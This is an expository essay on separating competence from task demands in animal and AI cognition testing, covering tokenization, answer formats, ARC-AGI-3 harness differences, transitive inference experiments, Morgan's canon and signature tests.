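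In 2010 Herrmann's group analysed differences between individuals on 15 tasks from their battery, which came close to testing configural invariance, the lowest level of measurement invariance. Both chimpanzees and children showed a factor for spatial tasks. The children's other results formed separate physical and social factors, while the chimpanzees' formed only one. By the standards of human testing, this makes it doubtful that a "social" average means the same thing in both species. The evidence is limited because about a hundred individuals per species is a small sample for 15 tasks, and tasks that nearly all the apes fail provide little information about differences between apes.

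Other researchers have looked for a general factor, like the one that links people's scores on different intelligence tests. Burkart (2017) sees growing evidence that animals have abilities that apply across many kinds of problem, but asks whether general intelligence in animals is real and whether it is the same construct as in humans. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes a review by Juliane Bräuer, Natalie Uomini and colleagues that rejects the idea of one package of skills. Chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each highly skilled in one area but poor in others that researchers have assumed to be linked to it. But a species can have a typical profile of strengths and still have a general factor that links its members' scores. For example, all crows could be better with tools than with social problems, while some crows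 were better than others at both.

The most direct evidence comes from correlations between individuals' scores on different cognitive tasks. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 such correlations in a 2020 meta-analysis, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* The average was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.09 to 0.29), which they called relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

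A correlation of that size could arise without any general ability. Suppose six tasks all use food as a reward and have nothing else in common except that hungrier animals try harder. If hunger accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in scores on each task, scores on every pair of tasks will correlate at 0.2. The first principal component will account for (1 + 5 × 0.2)/6, or about 33 per cent, of the variance, and a researcher could easily mistake it for intelligence. Boldness towards new objects or tolerance of people could have the same effect.

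Small samples can also produce a large first component by chance. If a researcher gives six unrelated tasks to 20 animals, the first component will account for about 30 per cent of the variance on average, because it captures chance correlations in the sample. Such a component will usually give positive weight to some tasks and negative weight to others, so researchers should check the signs of the weights as well as the percentage.

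Animals could also have a substantial general ability despite the same low average correlation. Scores from a few trials per animal depend heavily on luck, which weakens correlations. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 but only 40 per cent of the variance in each score is reliable, the scores will correlate at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With 20 animals, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so most studies of that size would fail to detect a correlation of 0.2. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to test the same animals repeatedly, measure their motivation directly and include tasks that do not use food.

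## Demands that differ between AI architectures

A psychologist who suspects that hunger spoiled a pigeon's results can't retest the bird in its original state, because it will have learned from its first attempt. Researchers who test AI models, however, can give a task to a fixed network, change one feature of the set-up, and give the task to an identical copy. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the set-up. This makes it much easier to follow Bitterman's advice to vary the conditions within each species. It also reveals demands that affect every item on a test, which an analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) between model families would miss.

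### Splitting text into tokens

The software that prepared text for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. People using commas group the digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, compared the two groupings by adding commas, which forced the software to split the numbers there. Each model received eight worked examples, then added two numbers of seven to nine digits. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6 per cent of the sums right without commas and 97.8 per cent with them. GPT-4 got 84.4 per cent right without commas and 98.9 per cent with them.

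Commas might have helped because they are common in written numbers, or because extra tokens give a model more computation. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations on GPT-3.5. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, so familiarity was not the reason. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left, as in 830,208,0, added just as many tokens but did not help.

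The errors also suggest that the way digits are grouped affects accuracy. When the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping. When the answer was longer, its accuracy without commas fell to 8.25 per cent. In nearly all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 suggests why. Adding the first tokens, 830 and 352, gives 1182, which has one digit too many for a single token. The final 2 has to go into the answer's second token, and a carry changes it to 3. With commas, the answer's tokens line up with those of the two numbers.

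Nearly all of GPT-3.5's 22-point gap therefore comes from the demand. The model could add such numbers and regroup their digits, but it did not regroup them unprompted. When the worked examples led it to copy out the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when it received the commas. Someone who pastes in figures without commas should still expect 75.6 per cent accuracy. But a researcher who compared GPT-3.5 with Llama 2, which receives every digit as a separate token, would be comparing tokenisation as well as arithmetic ability.

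Questions about letters create a similar demand. Most language models use subword tokens, which are words or parts of words. A subword model may receive "there" as a single token and must have learned from its training text which letters the token stands for. A byte-level model receives text as bytes, the small units computers use to store characters, so each English letter arrives separately. The CUTE benchmark tests how well models handle letters and words. One example of its questions, given in *StochasTok* (2025), is to add a "b" after every "e" in "there", which makes "thebreb".

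Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models at five sizes, from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. The byte models scored over 99 per cent on CUTE at every size, while the subword models rose from 70 per cent at the smallest size to 81 per cent at the largest. The gap cannot be attributed to tokenization alone, because the byte models were also trained with additional methods and used more computation, since a text is about four times as long in bytes as in subword tokens. Both kinds of model had also been trained on CUTE-style tasks before the test.

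Practice appears to matter a great deal. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, a subword model, into a byte-level one, and its CUTE score rose from 56.9 to 78.6. But the original subword model reached 72.9 after the same extra training. On these figures, 16 of the 21.7 points came from the training and 5.7 from the switch to bytes. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) also reports that a byte model scored 97.5 in a "pure" version of its CUTE experiment but 55.8 in a "diluted" one.

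CUTE contains its own control, because it asks for the same operations on letters in a word and on words in a sentence. A subword model receives most common words whole, so splitting hardly interferes with the word questions. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) gives results for a subword model of 7.5 billion parameters and a byte-level rival:

| Task | Subword model, words | Subword model, letters | Byte model, words | Byte model, letters |
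|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether it occurs | 69.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 59.8% |
| Delete | 29.6% | 16.4% | 20.6% | 22.3% |
| Insert | 15.9% | 9.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Substitute | 37.5% | 7.6% | 21.2% | 12.3% |
| Swap | 5.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 1.9% |

On substitution, the subword model scored 30 points lower with letters than with words, while the byte model scored only 9 points lower. This is good evidence that tokenization adds a demand. Neither model could swap even words, so their failures to swap letters provide little evidence about tokenization. The byte model was worse than the subword model at detecting whether a letter occurs in a word, a task where guessing scores 50 per cent. The subword model spelled 91.5 per cent of words correctly, so it usually had the information about letters that it failed to use in other tasks.

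Counting gives a similar result. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model from subword tokens to bytes. When the models answered directly, the conversion raised the score on a Chinese character-counting task from 12 to 36.5 per cent. But the original subword model scored at least 93 per cent when it wrote out its working first, so on this task the lack of intermediate steps had lowered its score far more than the subword tokens had.

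Writing out its working also placed a new demand on the byte version, because its long outputs ran into a length limit. On questions about which of two words is closer in spelling to a third, it hit the limit in 53 of 100 attempts and scored 48 per cent, while the original hit the limit in 33 and scored 67 per cent.

Some researchers put separators between the letters of a word so that a subword model receives each letter as its own token. *CharBench* (2025) objects that this also lengthens the input and makes it unlike the text the model learned from. The objection is reasonable, and the best answer is controls like those in the arithmetic experiment, which add separators without changing the grouping.

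### Choosing a letter or completing a sentence

A multiple-choice test requires a model to know the answer and to find it among the options. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, separated these requirements for two architectures. They trained a transformer and two versions of Mamba, a state-space model, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, with about 8 billion parameters per model. They gave the models MMLU questions in three formats.

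In the standard format, the prompt contains the question and four lettered options, and the tester takes the letter that the model rates most probable. A variant shows the same options but compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the fill-in format, known as cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester again compares the probabilities of the answer texts. With five worked examples in the prompt, the models scored as follows, where guessing would give 25 per cent:

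| Format | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options shown, answer by letter | 46.3% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Options shown, answer by text | 46.6% | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| Question only, answer by text | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.2% |

The Mamba models did well only when the prompt left out the answer options. With the options included, they did almost as badly when the tester scored the answer texts instead of the letters, so the letters were not the main obstacle. Waleffe and colleagues concluded that the Mamba models had the same knowledge as the transformer but needed more training to learn the format. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7 per cent in the standard format and the transformer scored 50.1, which reduced the gap from 17 points to about one.

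However, the fill-in format lowered the transformer's score by seven points. This format hides the options, which may stop a test-taker from using partial knowledge, for instance to rule out two of them. The near-tie is therefore strong evidence that the Mamba models knew more than their standard scores implied, but weaker evidence that all three models knew equally much. Neither format always gives higher scores. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), answering by letter scored 42 per cent on MMLU and filling in the answer scored 34 per cent in one condition, but the scores were 32 and 38 per cent in another.

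Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found more direct evidence by altering the networks. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, leaving a smaller network that still scored 66 per cent on MMLU but averaged only 39 per cent on benchmarks of knowledge and common sense that score the text of each answer. They then disabled a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. The MMLU score fell to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, while the average on the other benchmarks stayed at 39 per cent. In this network, one head condensed each option into the end of its line, and another used those summaries to select an answer. The model needed both heads to answer multiple-choice questions, regardless of the knowledge it stored.

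Bick and colleagues found the same two-step process in state-space models, but it was less precise and spread over more heads. They also built a state-space imitation of Llama by training each layer separately to copy the original. The imitation scored 64 per cent on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 on MMLU, where Llama scored 67. Restoring one of Llama's attention layers raised the MMLU score to 50.

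Most of the early MMLU gap comes from a demand of the test if the claim is that a state-space model knows less, but the gap partly reflects the ability being measured if the claim is that the model is worse at finding information in the text it is given. Waleffe and colleagues tested this ability with an invented phone book. The transformer gave the right number almost every time for phone books of up to about 4,000 tokens. The Mamba models began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens, though their wrong numbers often shared several digits with the right one. Naming the person before showing the phone book helped but did not remove the weakness. More training did not remove it either, although it had nearly closed the gap on MMLU.

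This kind of retrieval also matters outside multiple-choice tests. When Bick and colleagues disabled 30 retrieval heads in the full Llama model, its score on GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 27 to 8 per cent, while its average on the knowledge benchmarks fell only from 69 to 64. A tester who assumed that only the multiple-choice format required retrieval would overestimate how well a model without it could work through a long problem.

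Hybrid models largely avoid the difficulty by adding a few attention layers to a state-space model. Waleffe and colleagues built one with 4 attention layers out of 56. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it scored 53.6 per cent on MMLU, better than both the transformer and the pure Mamba-2. A version with further training on long texts looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. The attention layers seem to do the retrieval. When Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in another hybrid, Zamba2-7B, its MMLU score fell from 64 to 35 per cent. Some current models are hybrids too. Qwen3.5, from 2026, has one attention layer for every three layers with a fixed-size memory, according to Wang and colleagues. Results for pure state-space models may therefore not apply to the architectures that followed them.

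To test a diffusion language model such as LLaDA, the tester must decide how many blanks to provide and how many passes the model gets to fill them, whereas LLaMA3 writes until it stops. Scoring an answer by its probability also differs, because a left-to-right model computes that probability one token at a time, while a model like LLaDA can usually only estimate it from several random patterns of blanks. LLaDA's 17.6-point lead over LLaMA3 on GSM8K could reflect better arithmetic, different training or favourable settings. A tester could begin to separate these explanations by varying the number of blanks and passes and checking whether the lead remained.

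### What the harness keeps

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

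The two headline figures come from different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize published the results for all six levels:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, scores differed by 35.9 points between the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, more reasoning usually raised the score a lot, but with the Provider Adapter it made almost no difference. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning must use effort to work out the game again on each turn. The Provider Adapter also cost less, at $17,332 against $26,098 for the maximum setting.

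OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official harness at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, although it could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was reporting on its own model and did not give a separate score for each change, but later tests of Astra by the benchmark's makers support the general finding.

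Mixing results from the two harnesses can overstate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so 37 points of the apparent 92-point improvement came from the change of harness.

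Whether the Standard harness hides an ability depends on what the test should measure. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with only its own visible notes, and that every developer's model should face the same interface. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and a test of that skill should not preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. But the Provider Adapter is the fairer condition for testing whether Astra can discover the rules of a new game as people do, because human players remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

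Preserved reasoning gives a model something human players already have, but ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and other software for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Fair comparisons with people

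The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a general case for separating competence from performance in a 2020 article on comparing human and machine vision. He recommended giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each so that both face an equivalent problem. One of his examples was images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. The classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can call the image a pattern that slightly resembles an armadillo. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had people choose between labels too, people tended to pick the classifier's label, so the original difference came partly from the answers each was allowed to give.

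People and models can also receive unequal instructions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a dispute over sentences with several nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people outperformed language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The benefit to the models did not depend on the examples sharing the test's structures or vocabulary, which makes it less likely that the examples taught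 them the grammar rather than just showing them the task.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) studied how demands vary with a model's size. In one comparison, the tester either asks the model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Asking often gives worse results, because the model must judge language as well as follow the grammar. Hu and Frank found that such gaps were largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

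An identically worded test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. Suppose both have learned enough grammar to answer 80 per cent of a set of two-option questions, and guess on the rest. The large model always handles the format and scores 90 per cent. The small one handles it half of the time and otherwise guesses, so it scores 70. A researcher who plotted score against size might conclude that larger models have learned more grammar, when the models differ only in how well they handle the format. The tokenization results fit this pattern, since the subword models' disadvantage on CUTE shrank from 29 points at the smallest size to 19 at the largest, and commas made less difference to GPT-4 than to GPT-3.5.

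Human performance can also be a misleading standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of what people do. For example, critics may fault a neural network for being unable to explain its decisions, although people often give confident but wrong explanations of their own choices.

ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games under the official scoring, which rewards players for using few actions. The two figures are compatible, because a game can be solvable by people even if many players fail or take a roundabout route. ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which excludes everyone who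 gave up. This is a sensible standard for efficient play, but the average person performs below it.

### How far to remove demands

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability. They note that task demands and limits on computation can also cause failures. A model that fails a problem when it must answer at once may solve it when it can write out its working. Mechanisms inside a network can also interfere with each other. In small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, memorised answers could disrupt a general method that the network had already learned.

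If a tester changes the format, adds examples or supplies a memory whenever a model fails, the model may eventually pass by luck alone. A system that guesses on 100 four-option questions averages 25 per cent. If the tester tries 20 formats and reports only the best result, the guesser's reported score will average about 33 per cent. The tester can avoid this by choosing the format on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

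Besides luck, another danger is that an aid may do part of the task. A calculator does the addition in a sum, whereas commas in the numbers add no information about the answer. One check is to give the same aid to a system that does poorly on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games even with its reasoning preserved and its history condensed, so those settings were not enough on their own to solve the games. The comparison with Astra is imperfect because Astra's scores come from a different set of games, but it is evidence against the idea that any model would pass with enough help.

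Some demands are part of the ability being tested, and this part of the objection is harder to answer. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability. This works well for grammar, since a child can follow the rules of English without being able to comment on them. It helps less when people disagree about what the ability includes. A tester should therefore define the ability before seeing the results. Otherwise a supporter of state-space models could count retrieval as an auxiliary demand when those models fail and as part of reasoning when they succeed.

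Millière and Rathkopf discuss a disagreement over letter puzzles, such as what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or surpassed the average person on these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they do.

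A tester could check whether difficulty with counting explains the models' errors on the puzzles by asking them for the letter two places after O in the shuffled alphabet, with no analogy to solve. If the models failed this simpler task, their errors on the puzzles would be poor evidence about analogy. If they succeeded but still failed the puzzles, counting could not be the whole explanation. Even then, someone who defines analogical reasoning as the ability to apply a relation in an unfamiliar setting could argue that keeping track of the new order is part of that ability.

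## Equal scores produced by different processes

Two systems may reach the same score in different ways, even after a tester has removed every unintended cue and needless demand. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees soon got more than 90 per cent right on a matching task similar to the pigeons'. A person would do this task by looking for the picture that matches the sample. *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) reports that control conditions revealed the chimpanzees had instead learned 17 separate rules of the form "if this picture, choose that one". Those rules would not help them match a new picture.

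Philosophers call a hypothesis underdetermined when the evidence does not settle what to believe about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms. In holist underdetermination, a result conflicts with a hypothesis, but the researcher can't tell whether to give up the hypothesis or a background assumption, for example that the animal could see the apparatus. Auxiliary demands cause this problem. In contrastive underdetermination, two hypotheses fit the same data equally well, which can happen even when a test has no auxiliary demands.

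### Choosing B over D

Transitive inference means concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C. In the usual animal experiment, five arbitrary shapes have a fixed order, A to E, which the animal never sees as a whole. It gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D, which have never appeared together. Fish, pigeons, crows, rats, monkeys and chimpanzees have all preferred B.

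The list needs at least five items because the two end items are uninformative. A always earns food and E never does, so an animal could choose A over C just because choosing A has always been rewarded. B and D have each been the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another.

Even so, B can end up with a higher reward rate than D. Suppose an animal has 100 trials with each pair. It soon prefers A, which is always rewarded, and picks B over A by mistake only 5 times. C is rewarded only some of the time, so the animal picks D over C by mistake 20 times. It correctly picks B over C 80 times and D over E 95 times. Choosing B has then produced food on 80 of 85 trials (94 per cent), and choosing D on 95 of 115 (83 per cent). An animal that prefers whatever has been rewarded more reliably will choose B over D without any idea of an order. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact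 behavioral flexibility* describes this explanation, though the figures here are invented. The explanation depends on the learning rule, since an animal that went by the total number of rewards would choose D.

Value transfer theory does not require the animal to make any mistakes. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that the theory assumes some of the value of the rewarded shape in a pair transfers to the unrewarded one. Suppose A has its own value of 1, B, C and D have 0.5 each, and E has 0, and each shape also gains a fifth of the total value of the rewarded shape it is paired with. B then has 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70, C has 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.64, D has 0.63 and E has 0.13. All five values are in the right order, so the animal only has to pick the shape with the higher value.

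### Tests that separate reward from order

An experimenter can equalise reward histories by deciding in advance how often sugar or food follows each item. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* (2025), Giurfa, Lee and Macri did this with 211 bees held in small tubes. The bees learned about five odours and could not avoid the unrewarded trials, so odours B and D had equal reward histories. The bees showed no preference between B and D, whatever the order of training. Their responses depended mainly on recent experience and reward history. Giurfa and colleagues suggest that limited memory may prevent bees from solving the task, so the result does not show that a bee could never use an order.

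Paper wasps had passed a similar test in an earlier study, in which one colour in each pair came with an electric shock. But the wasps could move freely, so their choices affected how often they experienced each colour. Differences in that experience might therefore explain their preference for B.

Researchers can also separate the effects of reward and order by giving the animal many extra trials with D and E, so that D has been rewarded more than B but the order stays the same. After this training, some pigeons switched to D and others continued to choose B, according to a summary in Lazareva, Gazes and colleagues (2020), *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys*. A group average would have hidden this difference.

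Extra training does not always separate the two accounts. Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018), in *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, gave pigeons extra trials with C and D, and the birds still preferred B to D. This is a problem for value transfer, because a more valuable C should have raised the value of D. But D was never rewarded in those trials, so a simple count of rewards also predicts that pigeons will keep choosing B.

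Results with monkeys are clearer. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (2017), Jensen, Alkan and colleagues rewarded macaques for choosing F over G in a block of trials before teaching them the full list from A to G. The high initial value of F did not disrupt their learning of the list. Human participants, who were new to the task, briefly favoured F over unfamiliar items and then lost this bias. In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys* (2019), the same group found that monkeys learned to choose by order even when the rewards conflicted with it.

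A longer list allows a further test. With seven items, a researcher can compare B with D and B with F. Monkeys are faster and more accurate when the two items are further apart in the list, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. If an animal has something like a mental line with the items spread along it, distant items should be easier to tell apart. The value transfer example predicts almost no such effect, since B's value would exceed D's by 0.072 and F's by 0.075.

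Lazareva and colleagues tested more sophisticated reward models against the choices of 12 rhesus monkeys. They fitted each model to a monkey's own sequence of training trials, then predicted its choices on new pairs. For pairs that excluded both ends of the list, the better model predicted below-chance performance, but the monkeys scored well above chance. It also failed to predict their strong distance effects.

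In the same study, monkeys learned two separate lists, A to G and H to N, and then a single linking pair in which G beat H. A monkey that joins the lists should place everything in the first above everything in the second, including F above I, even though item I was near the top of its own list. The reward model accurately predicted choices between the lists, although theorists had expected such models to fail on these pairs, but it did not predict the monkeys' correct choices within the second list.

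Reward strength, at least in the forms tested, therefore explains monkeys' choices poorly. The same models have fitted pigeons' choices better, so a pigeon and a monkey that both choose B may do so for different reasons, or may rely on the same processes to different degrees. It is also uncertain how far a model refined on five shapes applies outside the laboratory, since a monkey's social hierarchy may contain scores of individuals (Allen, 2006).

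### GPT-4o and the animal task

Rane and colleagues applied this tradition to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced. They proposed five principles for testing language models:

1. Design controls as if trying to prove your own interpretation wrong.
2. Vary the materials. In one study of number in macaques, researchers needed seven sets of images to rule out cues such as the total dark area.
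3. Study the kinds of failure as well as the success rate.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism. Biologists say that meerkats "functionally" teach their pups to handle prey, which leaves open whether the adults know what the pups have yet to learn.
5. Adapt the test to the system, and note the system's limitations.

In their first experiment, Rane and colleagues listed six neighbouring pairs from a seven-item order in the prompt and asked which of two items was bigger. They varied the items and the wording ("bigger than" or the symbol >). Their second experiment copied the animal procedure. GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words, was told "correct" or "incorrect", and went on to the next pair. After ten trials with each of six neighbouring pairs, they tested it on new pairs that excluded both ends of the list.

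| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions about A and C, or B and D | 100% |
| Animal names, listed from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animal names, listed in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words learned by trial and error, with no mention of an order | 40% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4o had learned each neighbouring pair within three to five trials, so forgetting those pairs does not explain its failure on the new ones. Rane and colleagues concluded that it lacked a generalisable ability for transitive inference.

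The first experiment shows that GPT-4o's knowledge of real animals interfered with its use of the information in the prompt. The second is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion. The feedback didn't indicate that the words had an order, so a system could reasonably assume that "correct" applied only to the pair it had just seen. Animals also usually get many more trials. Researchers developed this procedure because animals can't read instructions, so using it on a language model is hard to reconcile with the fifth principle. A useful control would be to tell the model that the words form a ranking and leave everything else the same.

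### Order without step-by-step reasoning

Ruling out reward history still leaves several ways to choose B. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed a simple mathematical model of learning in neural networks. After training on neighbouring pairs, it judges a new pair of items *j* and *k* by

f(j, k) = rⱼ − rₖ,

where r is a number that the model has come to assign to each item. A positive result means that *j* ranks higher. Nobody builds the ranking in. It emerges unless the model represents every pair as an indivisible unit, in which case it has only a lookup table and can't generalise. A very broad class of simple learners will therefore pass the standard test, so a pass reveals little about which of them produced it.

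Cheng and Lippl made the test more informative by adding an exception. In one version, nine items are ranked from 1 to 9, with item 1 at the top, but the model is also taught that item 6 beats item 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 then form a loop that no single ranking can fit, so the model must partly memorise the pairs in it. Their theory predicts that this can distort the ranking so much that the model wrongly puts item 7 above item 3, although neither is in the loop. Small Llama and Qwen models that had passed the standard test after fine-tuning behaved in line with the theory. When the researchers limited how far training could change the models, accuracy on items 3 and 7 eventually fell below chance, while accuracy on items 1 and 3 never did.

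Success can also hide differences that other measures reveal. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small transformers only on pairs of neighbouring items. Even when accuracy on distant pairs was at its maximum, the networks' confidence and the separation between the items' internal representations increased with the distance between the items. Singh also found that a pretrained language model's representations of sizes and digits formed a line, while those of months formed a circle.

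A system might instead work through the relations one at a time. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, call this the algebraic strategy and the use of a learned line the geometric strategy. The two predict opposite effects of distance. If the position of each item on the line carries independent random error with standard deviation σ, the chance of ordering two items correctly at distance d is

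Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1.5, accuracy rises from 83 per cent at distance 2 to over 99 per cent at distance 6. If a system must instead complete d steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, and one slip spoils the answer, accuracy falls from 0.95² = 90 per cent to 0.95⁶ = 74 per cent.

Russin and colleagues found both patterns in the same people. Forty participants learned the order of seven items with feedback. When tested from memory, they did better on items further apart in the order. When they saw new items with the relations displayed on the screen, they did worse and took longer as the distance increased. Similarly, 15 of 18 language models did better with distance on familiar facts, such as which country has more people, and worse with distance on invented facts in the prompt, such as who is taller than whom.

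GPT-4o showed the ordinary distance effect in Rane and colleagues' first experiment, although that prompt also contained the relations. It is not clear whether the difference in models or the difference in prompts reversed the effect. The direction of a distance effect is therefore evidence of how a system handled one version of the task, and may not hold for another.

Researchers can check such an interpretation in neural networks by intervening on them. In Qwen3-32B, Russin and colleagues erased the direction in the model's internal representations that encoded rank. Accuracy on familiar facts fell, but accuracy after written reasoning about relations in the prompt did not. Disabling 32 attention heads that attend to the prompt had roughly the opposite effect. These results are much stronger evidence for two processes than the distance effects alone. Researchers cannot intervene this cleanly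 in most animals. Russin and colleagues know of no non-human animal that has shown the reversed distance effect.

### Morgan's canon

When two explanations fit, many psychologists have followed Morgan's canon, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one would do. Researchers who apply it to the choice between B and D would favour reward history over an inferred order until a further test rules reward history out. Rane and colleagues recommend the canon to AI researchers to guard against reading human abilities into a model.

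Many philosophers reject Morgan's canon. One objection, made by Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick among others, is that "higher" and "lower" have no clear meaning. Writers have used them to contrast association with reasoning, reflex with conscious thought, and perception with concepts. Neural networks that learn a ranking are hard to classify in these terms. They learn through many small adjustments after feedback, which looks like association, but they acquire an ordered representation, which psychologists had offered as the alternative to association.

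Simplicity does not justify Morgan's canon either, because an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that chimpanzees' behaviour in many experiments can be explained by a single ability, understanding something of what others see and know. The supposedly simpler account needs a separate learned rule for each experiment, and critics complain that its defenders add each rule only after seeing the result. Sober argues more generally that preferring a simpler hypothesis makes sense only with background assumptions about the case at hand. Fitzpatrick therefore rejects any blanket bias towards explanations that invoke lower mental processes.

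A more defensible version of the canon relies on evolution. Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that Morgan himself rejected simplicity as a criterion. He thought higher faculties had evolved from lower ones and so should be rarer. If associative learning is common among animals, it is a sensible first guess for an unfamiliar species. Irina Mikhalevich has replied that it may look common partly because researchers choose it as the explanation whenever the evidence is inconclusive. A language model has no place on the evolutionary tree, so this defence gives no reason to expect lower processes in it. A researcher would need a different argument, for example that a particular shortcut is easy to learn from the model's training text.

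The canon also treats wrongly crediting an animal with an ability as a worse mistake than wrongly denying it one. Which mistake matters more depends on how people will use the answer, and a fixed rule can't account for that.

### Signature tests

In 2022, Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the signature test, which looks for the errors, limits and biases that a proposed process would produce. They argued that comparative psychologists focus too much on whether animals succeed, because too many processes could explain a success. In the encyclopedia, a signature is any pattern of evidence that narrows the range of possible explanations, and some signatures narrow it far more than others.

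Dividing the probability of a result under one explanation by its probability under the other gives one measure of how strongly the result favours the first. Suppose an animal has a 90 per cent chance of preferring B to D whether it uses reward history or an order. The ratio is 1, so the result favours neither explanation. Now suppose that, after extra rewards for D, the chance of still preferring B is 80 per cent if the animal uses an order and 10 per cent if it uses reward history. A preference for B then favours the order by 8 to 1.

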